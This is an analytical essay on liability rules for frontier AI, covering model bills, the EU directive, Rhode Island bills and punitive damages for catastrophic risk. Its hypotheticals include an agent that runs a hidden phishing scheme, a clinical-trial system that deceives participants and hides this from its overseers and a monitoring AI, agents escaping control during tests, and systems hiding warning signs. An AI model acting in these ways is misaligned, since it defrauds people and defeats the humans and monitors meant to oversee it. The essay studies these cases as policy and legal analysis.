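In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill covers only frontier models, which it defines as models that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and that could kill or seriously injure people, or disrupt critical infrastructure, if they ran without meaningful human control. The institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), describes them as models trained with 10^26 operations. Under the bill itself, a company can also count as a frontier developer by developing, maintaining or controlling a frontier model, however little computing power it used.

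The developer counts as the manufacturer unless someone else substantially altered the model. To use this exception, the developer must prove that the alteration caused the harm and that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Routine fine-tuning is not a substantial alteration, nor is any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that publishes a model's weights could therefore be liable even if someone else removes the safety training, because that is a well-known risk of publishing them.

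The model bill keeps the three traditional kinds of defect and adds factors for courts to consider:

- **Control.** Whether a person could have understood, directed and stopped the model in time to prevent the harm. A stop button that takes ten minutes to work is of little use against an agent that sends a thousand emails a minute.
- **Safety and security.** Whether the companies involved managed foreseeable risks, protected the model's weights from theft, built safeguards against misuse and monitored the model after release.
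- **Testing.** Whether the developer's tests were rigorous and independent enough, and whether it tested the controls under realistic conditions as well as in a sandbox.

Most of these factors concern what the developer did, so a trial over a defect would look much like a trial over negligence. The bill does more to address missing evidence. It would require developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce these records, even because it had never made them, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case.

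Courts would judge a model in light of the state of the art, meaning the best knowledge and practice at the time. But a developer that matched it could still lose if its controls, protocols or testing fell short of the bill's factors. This matters because every major lab may have the same problem, as OpenAI said after the Hugging Face break-in.

Another clause would bar a developer from arguing in its defense that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Without this clause, a developer might argue that the model's action, like a criminal's free choice, relieves everyone else of responsibility. The clause would not help the plaintiff prove that the model was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

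The two American bills divide liability along the supply chain differently. Suppose a court finds a developer responsible for 80 percent of a $10 million loss and a hospital that used its model responsible for the other 20 percent. Under the model bill, the two would be jointly and severally liable, so the victims could collect the full $10 million from either of them. Whichever paid could then recover the other's share. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court would dismiss the hospital from the case if the developer was present and solvent and the hospital had neither substantially modified nor deliberately misused the model.

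Under both bills, customers could owe more if the developer goes bankrupt, as it probably would after a catastrophe. The hospital could owe the whole $10 million under the model bill, and it could owe whatever the developer would have owed under the AI LEAD Act. This gives customers a reason to avoid risky developers, but it also exposes them to losses they had little power to prevent and could rarely afford.

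That fits poorly with the institute's argument for the model bill. The institute complains that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot properly test or repair the model, and its bill would void such contracts. The AI LEAD Act would also forbid developers to use contracts that unreasonably limit their liability. Neither bill protects the smaller company if the developer runs out of money.

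### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the EU market, or first put to commercial use there, after December 8, 2026. A substantial update after that date can bring an older model under the new rules.

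Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The plaintiff does not have to describe a safer design. The preamble addresses trained models almost directly by stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for the harm that behaviour causes.

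The plaintiff must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions make this easier. Courts will presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the plaintiff only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. In an AI case, the plaintiff does not have to explain how the system works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

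A criminal's involvement does not reduce a company's liability if a defect in its product also caused the damage. This rule could matter a great deal when weak safeguards let someone misuse a model.

The directive also lets a company escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the company controlled the product. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence could excuse a new kind of failure that no existing test would have found, which is the risk that Weil wants developers to pay for. Countries can depart from the defence under certain conditions, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

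Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use for work. Purely financial losses do not qualify. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses themselves.

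### Liability for conduct that would be wrongful in a human

Victims of fraud by a human assistant can sue the assistant and often the employer. But an AI agent that commits fraud has no money, its user may have done nothing wrong, and its developer may have taken reasonable care. Two Rhode Island bills from 2025 would make the developer pay in that case. Representative Lauren Carson introduced H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), in January. Senator Victoria Gu introduced S 358, which Weil helped design, in February. BillTrack50's summary, *RI S0358* (2025), describes the same main provisions.

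Gu said the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms", according to What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site. The bill resembles the rule that makes employers pay for torts their employees commit at work. A developer could be liable however careful it had been, but the plaintiff would have to show that the AI system did something wrong.

**Covered models.** H 5224 applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, and to copies and modified versions of them. A fine-tuned version counts as a new model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it counts as a version of the old model only if the fine-tuning cost no more than $1 million. In what looks like a drafting error, a model fine-tuned for $5 million would meet neither definition unless someone combined it with other software.

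**Injuries to non-users.** Only people who were not using the model could claim, which fits Weil's focus on strangers. Their injury would have to satisfy the harm requirement in an ordinary negligence case, and they could not claim for defamation.

The plaintiff must show that the model caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it.

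**Innocent users and intermediaries.** The bill would make the developer liable only if neither the user nor any company that fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, the developer would not be liable because the terrorist intended the harm, even though this is one of the main catastrophes that motivate these proposals. The product bills would cover it if the plaintiff could show that weak safeguards were a defect.

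**Presumed mental states.** Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew. Fraud, for instance, requires an intention to deceive. If a jury would infer that intention from a person's actions, the bill would require the jury to presume that an AI system that acted similarly had the same intention. The developer could offer evidence against the presumption, but could not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states.

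**The human-standard defence.** Under the bill, the developer would not be liable if it proved that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. This overlaps with what the plaintiff must already prove, because conduct that would be negligent in a person falls below that standard by definition. The defence also limits the developer's incentive to make the model safer than a human. Even if a driverless car could react ten times faster than a person, its developer would owe nothing for a crash that a careful human driver could not have avoided.

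The "capabilities failure" defence would also protect the developer from liability if the model performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human. Suppose a town uses a model to predict floods, and the model misses one that a careful forecaster could also have missed. Residents whose houses flooded could not recover damages under the bill.

### The 2026 version and the objections to it

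Carson introduced a new version, H 8052, in February 2026. The bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), drops the size threshold, so anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system could be liable. It also drops the restriction to non-users and the harm requirement borrowed from negligence.

One change in H 8052 fixes a serious flaw in the 2025 text. Under the 2025 text, the developer is not liable if the user could have anticipated the conduct, even if the user took every reasonable precaution. As stories about misbehaving agents spread, users could anticipate more of what agents do, and the bill would cover less. A developer could speed this up by warning every customer that its agent might break the law. H 8052 instead excludes harm that resulted from negligence by the user or an intermediary. The developer pays if both were careful, and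 otherwise the victim can sue whichever of them was negligent.

Other changes help developers. In the 2025 text, the two defences apply only to strict liability under the bill, so the victim can still sue for negligence. In the 2026 text, each is an "absolute defense" to liability of any kind. Suppose a company advertises a diagnostic model as better than any doctor, although its own tests found otherwise, and the model misses a tumour that a careful doctor might also have missed. Today the patient might be able to sue over the company's negligence or its broken promises, but under H 8052 the human-standard defence could block both claims, which could leave some victims worse off than if there were no bill. The defences also refer to a "covered model", a term the new version no longer defines, so a court would have to decide which systems they protect.

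TechNet (2026), a technology industry association, opposed H 8052 in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee. It argues that strict liability should apply only to inherently dangerous activities and would remove the incentive to invest in safety. The incentive argument is wrong for a developer that can pay for the harm it causes. TechNet also objects that AI systems have no intentions, so presuming them is an "unworkable legal fiction". But the bill only applies a test that juries already use for people, and it works the same way whether or not AI systems have minds.

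TechNet's objection to the defences is stronger than its objection to the causation rule. Much of what a general-purpose model does has no settled human standard, and a court would struggle to distinguish a capabilities failure from negligence. On causation, TechNet points out that tracing an injury to a particular development decision is hard. That is a problem for design-defect claims, but a plaintiff under H 8052 would only have to trace the injury to what the AI system did.

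The disagreement over control is more serious. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argues that a model's original developer often cannot see or control how other companies use it, and that whoever controls a step should answer for it. The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier developers alone control the training, testing and safeguards that determine whether a model is safe. Both are partly right. A hospital knows its patients better than the developer does, but it cannot retrain the model. The Rhode Island bills partly follow the coalition's principle. Under either version, the developer is liable only when nobody further down the chain was to blame, so a hospital's carelessness would relieve the developer of liability.

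Open models are the hardest case. TechNet (2025) warned that H 5224 would "completely foreclose" the open release of large models, because their developers could not account for everything people might do with them. This overstates the problem, since the bill excludes harm that a user or intermediary intended or could have anticipated. But a company that published its model's weights could have to pay for unforeseen conduct years later, when it could no longer monitor or repair the model.

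That prospect would make a company think harder before publishing, which is the purpose of strict liability. An exemption would also encourage developers to avoid liability by giving their models away. But the risk of losing useful models is greater here, because the publisher may earn nothing from most of the people who benefit. This objection is strongest against H 8052, which would also treat a student who fine-tunes a small open model at home as a developer.

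### An agent that turns to phishing

Weil uses an example to show what the Rhode Island bills add. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal the recipients' identities. It hides the scheme so well that even a careful user would neither notice nor prevent it. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims might lose a lawsuit because they could not name a precaution that would have protected them.

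Suppose that the agent takes $3,000 from each of 2,000 people, or $6 million in all.

| Rule | What the victims must prove | Who pays | Where the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A defect, perhaps by describing a safer design | The developer, or the user if the developer is insolvent | The safer design might not have stopped the emails |
| Model bill | A defect under state law and the bill's factors | The developer and possibly the user | State law may not cover purely financial loss |
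| EU directive | Less safety than people have a right to expect | Nobody, for the stolen money | The directive excludes purely financial loss |
| H 5224 and S 358 | Conduct that would be wrongful in a human and that the user neither intended nor could have anticipated | The developer | The user could have anticipated the scheme |
| H 8052 | Conduct that would be wrongful in a human and that the user neither intended nor carelessly allowed | The developer | The user was careless |

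Under the AI LEAD Act, the victims might propose a filter that holds back mass emails asking for passwords. The developer would reply that an agent able to hide its actions from the user could have evaded the filter. The victims could then ask the jury to infer a defect, arguing that a sound agent does not commit crimes when an honest user asks it to start a business. But the inference depends on what "ordinarily" causes such incidents, and courts have seen very few of them. The victims' loss would qualify, because the bill covers financial injury.

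The Future of Life Institute's factors favor the victims. The user had no realistic way to see or stop what the agent was doing. But the bill does not define harm, and state product liability law generally excludes financial loss unless it follows from an injury or damage to property. The user also counts as a "deployer", which includes anyone who uses a frontier model, even for their own purposes. The victims could therefore also sue the user if they could show that running the agent was a sufficiently direct cause of the theft. In its summary, the institute promises that liability "only falls on frontier AI developers", but the bill's wording is broader.

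In Europe, an agent that steals from strangers plainly lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. A victim who developed diagnosed depression could claim for it under the directive, but none of the 2,000 could use the directive to recover the $3,000. They would have to rely on national law for that.

The central question is easy to answer under Rhode Island's approach. Phishing and identity theft are crimes when a person commits them, the jury could presume the intention to deceive, and neither defence would apply, because no profession has a standard of care that permits fraud. The victims would find it harder to prove that the user was innocent, because they have never met the user and may not know what instructions the agent received. If the user had told the agent to make money by any means, a jury might decide that the user could have anticipated illegal conduct. The victims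 would then have to sue the user for negligence, and an individual running a small internet business is unlikely to have $6 million.

Under the 2025 bills, a developer could also argue that the theft of the money does not meet the harm requirement, because negligence law limits liability for purely financial loss. H 8052 removes that argument. Every version also requires the victims to trace the emails to a particular model, and this agent has hidden the evidence.

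### Harm before a model is sold

A model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Product liability fits such cases badly because it developed for goods that someone has sold. Under the AI LEAD Act, a plaintiff must show that the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and an experimental model has not been sold or distributed. The model bill does not expressly require a sale, but it relies on state product liability law, which usually does.

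The EU directive exempts a company that neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service includes its first commercial use in the EU, and a company that builds a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A developer that used an unreleased model to run part of its business in Paris could therefore be liable. A test in California would not count as use in the EU, even if the agents broke into computers in Paris. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive in any case, because it is a company.

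Some members of the European Parliament want to close this gap. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 debate, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called for a new liability act that would cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. In an interview that month, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said recent incidents had led several members to see gaps in the law's protection against harmful experiments (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

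The conduct approach does not depend on a sale, so it seems better suited to accidents during testing. But the 2025 Rhode Island bills exclude conduct that the user could have anticipated, which can protect a developer that is also the user. A company that tests a model's hacking abilities, for example, can anticipate that the model might hack something. The more foreseeable the accident, the more likely the developer is to escape strict liability, and the victim would then have to rely on negligence.

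H 8052 comes closer to closing the gap. The bill would make a developer liable for harm from a careful test, and the victim of a careless test could sue for negligence. But negligence law limits recovery for financial loss, so the victim of a careless test could receive less than the victim of a careful one. A legislature could avoid this by providing that a developer does not count as a user of its own model.

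## Calculating punitive damages for harms too large to compensate

If Hugging Face recovered the cost of cleaning up the break-in, OpenAI would still pay nothing for the greater harm that hundreds of uncontrolled agents might have done. Weil proposes that when an AI system injures someone in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, courts should make the developer pay compensatory damages for the injury and punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

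Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. The developer is lucky, because a system willing to do this for one trial might have had larger goals and waited until it could do more damage. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but had no good reason to be confident that any failure would be this small.

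Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. Punitive damages would equal the expected harm, which is 0.2 percent of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

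Criminal law already punishes some harms that did not happen. Weil said on AXRP that attempted murder brings a longer sentence than an assault that shows no intent to kill. But the longer sentence depends on the attacker's intent, and the developer of the trial system intended no harm.

### The formula

Every participant in the trial suffered the same loss from the same cause, so dividing the $2 billion is easy. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for cases where the injuries differ:

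S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- **S** is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- **N** is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct. To find it, the jury multiplies the probability of each uninsurable disaster by the harm it would do and adds up the results.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of it.
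- **EP** measures how far preventing this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. Economists call this kind of measure an elasticity.
- **EA** is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Weil's illustration on the AXRP podcast assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million a life. The second, which is also the risk in Weil's example of the $100 billion bet, comes to $80 billion. N is the sum, $81 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the risk of extinction.

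Now suppose the developer should have expected the system to cause 100 lawsuits of equal size. If all 100 injuries are equally closely related to the catastrophic risk, EP/EA is 1 and each plaintiff receives $810 million, a hundredth of $81 billion.

Suppose instead that only 20 of the plaintiffs were hurt because the system deceived its overseers, which is also how it might cause a catastrophe. The other 80 were hurt by ordinary mistakes, such as a misread prescription, and preventing those mistakes would not reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 for the 20 and 0 for the 80, so EA is 0.2. Each of the 20 receives $81 billion × 1/100 × 5, or $4.05 billion, in punitive damages, and the other 80 receive only compensatory damages. The punitive awards still add up to $81 billion. When the injuries differ in size, the punitive awards add up to N only if EA gives more weight to the larger injuries.

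Because of the elasticities, the developer can't reduce its punitive damages by fixing a problem unrelated to the catastrophic risks. If it eliminated the misread prescriptions, it would save the compensatory damages in 80 cases, but the remaining 20 plaintiffs would still receive $4.05 billion each. Halving both catastrophic risks would save the developer $40.5 billion, even if it prevented none of the 100 lawsuits.

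### Where uninsurable harm begins

N includes only disasters too large to compensate, so it requires a damage threshold. Weil set this at $1 trillion in the paper, but suggested in the AXRP interview starting nearer $10 billion, roughly the most that current insurance policies cover.

Both disasters in the example exceed either threshold, since a million deaths amount to $10 trillion of harm. The choice of threshold matters for smaller disasters. Suppose the system also had a 1 percent chance of killing 50,000 people, which would be $500 billion of harm. With a threshold of $1 trillion, this risk is not counted in N, and the developer would owe compensatory damages if the disaster happened. With a threshold of $10 billion, the risk adds $5 billion to N, and each of the 20 awards rises from $4.05 billion to $4.3 billion.

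A threshold that is too high leaves a gap in deterrence, because compensatory damages alone would not fully deter a developer worth $50 billion from risking a $500 billion disaster. A threshold that is too low can charge the developer twice, first through punitive damages after a warning shot and again through compensatory damages if the disaster happens later. Weil would start with a low threshold and raise it for developers who prove that they can insure for more. If a developer had a $100 billion policy, only disasters above $100 billion would count towards N.

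For AI, even $10 billion may be too high at first. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, say that the market cannot currently insure extreme AI catastrophes because insurers have no stable record of losses to price from and a single event could exceed any one insurer's capital. They propose catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. They estimate that five major developers could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover, and that the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. A developer could also pay from its own assets.

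The value assigned to a life affects the result even more. Tort awards tend to be lower than the regulators' $10 million, partly because almost no state compensates people for the loss of their own lives. The estate can sue for losses before the death, such as hospital bills, and close relatives can sue for their own losses. Weil points out that by this logic the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because there would be no bills and no surviving relatives. In the example, N would fall from $81 billion to $1 billion or less. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but wants states to amend their wrongful-death statutes to include the value of a person's life to that person.

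### Estimating the probabilities at trial

A judge would decide whether punitive damages were available, and a jury would set the amount after hearing experts from both sides. Estimating CP is routine because juries already estimate compensatory damages, but N and the elasticities are much harder to estimate.

Weil suggests using model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do and tends to do. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model could take it, and another the chance that a capable model would take it. If the first were 10 percent and the second 1 in 1,000, the chance of that catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000. The sum over the listed routes would be a lower bound on N, since nobody can list every route. Experts could also testify about warning signs such as deception, resistance to shutdown, or a tendency to collude with other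 AI systems. Weil names METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour, as candidates for the work.

The jury would have to estimate the risk as it stood when the developer trained or released the system. By the time of the trial, the developer will probably have withdrawn the system, so the remaining risk may be close to zero. The estimate should be the one a reasonable person would have made with the information the developer had or should have had.

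In the post that gives the formula, Weil tells evaluators not to raise their estimates just because an accident happened, since nobody knew about it when the system was released. But Weil's case for preferring juries to regulators relies on the failure as evidence. These positions are compatible if jurors use the failure only as evidence of what a careful developer would have found beforehand. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system tricked sick people may still raise their estimates just because it happened.

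The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that needs no probabilities. *Foom Liability*, a blog post, takes its title from "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasons that the scenario is so specific that many near misses should exist for every real case. Hanson's formula is

D = (M + H) × F^n

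where D is the damages owed and H is the harm the victims suffered. Lawmakers would choose M, a sum greater than zero, and F, a multiplier greater than one. The exponent n (a capital N in the original) is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

1. The system was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It could do a wide range of tasks.
4. It deceived people intentionally.
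5. Its owners monitored it negligently.
6. Its values changed greatly.
7. It fought its owners for control of itself.
8. It stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 3, and a jury found that the clinical-trial system met conditions 2, 4 and 5. The developer would owe ($10 million + $10 million) × 27, or $540 million, compared with about $2 billion under Weil's approach. If the system had met all eight conditions, the developer would owe about $131 billion.

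Hanson is less worried about extinction than Weil is, and wants a policy that would help a lot if the danger is great and impose little burden if it is small. The formula would also make damages easier to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said of the proposal that he "could see it actually helping" if every country enforced it. In a LessWrong post also titled *Foom Liability*, one reader said they had at first taken the proposal for a near-total ban on the most advanced AI but had come to prefer it to a ban or a pause.

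Weil told AXRP that the formula is fairly arbitrary and would limit juries' discretion less than it appears to. It gives every condition the same weight, and several of them are matters of degree. A jury would have to decide, for example, how large a change in a system's values counts as great. If two systems met the same three conditions, their developers would owe the same amount for the same injury, even if one system was a thousand times more likely to cause a catastrophe.

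AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested a compromise in which experts would spend a year working out a simple rule that approximates Weil's formula. Weil would welcome such a rule but does not think anyone can write it yet. Judges are unlikely to impose one on juries, although experts could present it in testimony. A legislature could write the rule into a statute and amend it as knowledge improved.

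### Deterrence theory and current law

Weil's proposal extends an established economic theory. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a factory's leaks do $1 million of harm each, but the victims can trace only one leak in four. If the factory paid $4 million for each traced leak, including $3 million in punitive damages, it would pay an average of $1 million per leak and have the right incentive to prevent them.

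In general, total damages equal the harm divided by the probability of having to pay. A developer will never pay in full for an uninsurable catastrophe, so no multiplier applied to the catastrophe can work. Weil therefore applies punitive damages to a different event. This departs from Polinsky and Shavell's example, in which a factory pays for leaks that happened.

Under the economic theory, punitive damages should not depend on how badly the defendant behaved. Calandrillo (2012) says that deterrence does not justify requiring morally reprehensible or intentional conduct, and that courts must award punitive damages without it when a defendant has escaped liability before. Calandrillo also warns that enormous awards based only on how offensive the conduct was can deter too much and raise prices.

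US courts have not adopted this view and still require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which Weil compares to very serious negligence. Weil thinks one reason is that many judges and scholars see these damages as a way to express society's disapproval, which makes little sense for a developer that took reasonable care. Weil wants lawyers to argue for the change but does not expect courts to make it, since they did not follow the more prestigious Polinsky and Shavell either. A state legislature could remove the requirement.

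Some AI cases could meet the existing standard. Slides from George Mason University (2026) on chatbot liability list product cases that led to punitive damages, including some where a company knew its product carried an increased risk but did not adequately study its safety. Ramakrishnan thinks punitive damages may be appropriate when a developer released a model knowing there was a highly significant risk that it would malfunction. California's allegation that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing might support a finding of recklessness, although OpenAI could reply that it can't measure a model's hacking abilities with the safeguards on.

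Even when a plaintiff proves malice, the award usually reflects the harm they suffered. According to The American Enterprise, a jury recently found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" towards a plaintiff known as K.G.M. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages.

The Constitution is a harder obstacle, because a state statute cannot override it. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the buyer of a car that BMW had secretly repainted won $4,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages after an appeal. The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated the Due Process Clause. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the actual or potential harm, and the civil penalties for comparable conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court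 rejected a punitive award of $145 million where compensatory damages were $1 million, and said that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional.

In the clinical-trial example, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 200 to 1. If the court capped it at 9 to 1, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion risk.

The reference to potential harm may not cover most of the harm Weil wants to count. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it said that the potential harm in such comparisons was harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring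 people outside the case. Nearly all of the harm in Weil's N would fall on such people. Trout calls the proposal an unprecedented use of punitive damages that may violate the Due Process Clause.

Weil replies that the due process cases are partly about fair notice, and that a statute announcing the charge in advance would give developers that notice. A statute could also set a civil penalty of similar size, which would help under the third *Gore* factor. Neither step would remove the limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages or the rule against punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. A legislature might do better to avoid punitive damages and create a separate penalty, payable to the state, for taking uninsurable risks.

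Another difficulty is that some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages for their customers, because the punishment is meant to fall on the wrongdoer. Other states, such as Delaware, do allow it. Weil wants compulsory insurance to add a more cautious decision-maker. If the insurer owes nothing for uninsurable risks, its premiums will reflect only the smaller harms, and an overconfident developer will face no one who has money at stake in the larger ones. A statute that adopts Weil's punitive damages would have to make them insurable for them to work together with compulsory insurance.

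A change made by judges would probably extend beyond AI. Weil thinks it would be odd for courts to drop the malice requirement for AI alone, so the change might also apply to, for example, a private laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Weil expects the wider effects to be small, because federal or state regulation already displaces tort claims in many industries that could cause a catastrophe.

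### Catastrophes without warning shots

Under Weil's proposal, a developer pays for the uninsurable risk only if a smaller accident comes first. If developers and their insurers are confident that one won't, they can ignore the punitive damages. Filan worried that the most capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Trout also doubts that courts will find enough smaller harms related to the uninsurable ones.

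Weil told AXRP that punitive damages can work without many warning shots, as long as each dangerous AI system is very likely to produce one before it causes a catastrophe. If the threat of punitive damages worked perfectly, developers might take enough care to prevent any warning shots. Weil expects some dangerous systems to reveal themselves early because they pursue narrow or short-term goals and don't try to avoid being caught. Others might try to seize control of their own servers and fail. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different version might, and a developer can't be sure which it has built. But Weil accepts that some kinds of catastrophe may have no near misses and would need other policies.

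The incidents in California's complaint suggest that agents can escape and do limited damage without causing a catastrophe. But such an incident leads to punitive damages only if somebody sues and wins. Many of these incidents may have injured nobody, and negligence law often does not cover the purely financial losses they caused.

Suppose the clinical-trial system had only a 10 percent chance of causing a warning shot. If the developer had to pay $2 billion after a warning shot, its expected payment would be only $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. To make the expected payment $2 billion, the jury would have to award $20 billion. Weil's formula allows for this if CT is the compensable harm the developer should have expected in advance, which is 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million. But Weil suggests in the post on the formula that the jury could measure the harm the system actually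 did. CT would then be $10 million, and the award would be too small by a factor of ten.

A related objection is that developers might suppress small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, they might train a model not to deceive people in clinical trials, which would remove evidence of its tendency to deceive. Weil calls this "a failure mode I'm worried about". The formula offers some protection, because a developer that reduces compensable harm without reducing N still owes the same punitive damages, unless it eliminates the compensable harm.

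That protection fails sooner than Weil suggests, because the developer can't pay more than it has. The table shows what happens to a developer worth $50 billion when N is $2 billion and the jury adjusts the award for the chance of a warning shot.

| Chance of a warning shot | Award needed | Amount the developer can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $4 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
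| 10 percent | $20 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 4 percent | $50 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 percent | $200 billion | $50 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1 percent | $2 trillion | $50 billion | $50 million |

As long as the chance of a warning shot is at least 4 percent, suppressing warning shots does not reduce the developer's punitive damages. Below that, each further reduction in the chance saves the developer money, although the risk to everyone else has not changed. The proposal therefore works best against dangers that usually appear in small ways first, and worst against a system that is good at hiding them, which is the kind of misalignment many researchers fear most.

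### Unpredictable juries and unpayable awards

Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by very large factors. If one witness puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, the first estimate implies $80 billion of expected harm and the second $80 trillion. Trout expects juries' estimates to be ad hoc and vary widely, and thinks a developer might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

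Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased. A developer decides how much care to take before it knows which jury it will face, so it bases that decision on the average award it expects. The jury also considers one system that has already failed in a particular way, which is a narrower question than whether AI in general will cause human extinction. Regulators have to estimate the danger too when they decide how strict to make their rules.

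The comparison with regulators is only partly convincing. A regulator deciding whether to require $400 million of safety work needs to know only whether the work would prevent more than $400 million of expected harm. It can make the right decision even if its estimate of the risk is wrong by a factor of ten, whereas a jury that made the same error would award ten times the correct amount or a tenth of it.

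Unpredictable awards also cause harm. Rhee, in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages*, argues that the main problem with punitive damages is the risk of rare, extreme awards, which can put companies in financial distress. The Supreme Court had expressed a similar concern in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), when it cut the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill from $2.5 billion to about $500 million.

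For companies with limited assets, variation between juries weakens deterrence even if the average award is right. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but 19 out of 20 juries would award nothing and the other would award $400 billion. The average award is still $20 billion, but a developer worth $50 billion could pay at most $50 billion, so its average payment would be $2.5 billion.

Even accurate juries would sometimes award more than a developer owns. In the extinction example, the 20 plaintiffs would be entitled to $81 billion between them, and a developer worth $50 billion would run out of money after paying 12 of them. The developer would then be judgment-proof, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

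Punitive damages would still deter far more than compensatory damages can. Without punitive damages, the developer has $50 billion to lose in either disaster, so it counts the 1 in 10,000 risk as $5 million and the 1 in 1,000,000 risk as $50,000. With punitive damages, it can expect to lose the whole $50 billion, because the smaller lawsuits are very likely. The developer will not release the system unless it would bring in more than $50 billion.

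As with compensatory damages, though, a developer that expects to go bankrupt gains nothing from partial improvements, such as safety work that cuts N from $81 billion to $60 billion. Compulsory insurance would help only to the extent that insurers were willing to sell it.

Bankruptcy might also leave the 80 people injured by ordinary mistakes, and the last few of the 20, with nothing. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the developer to pay everyone's compensatory damages before any punitive damages.

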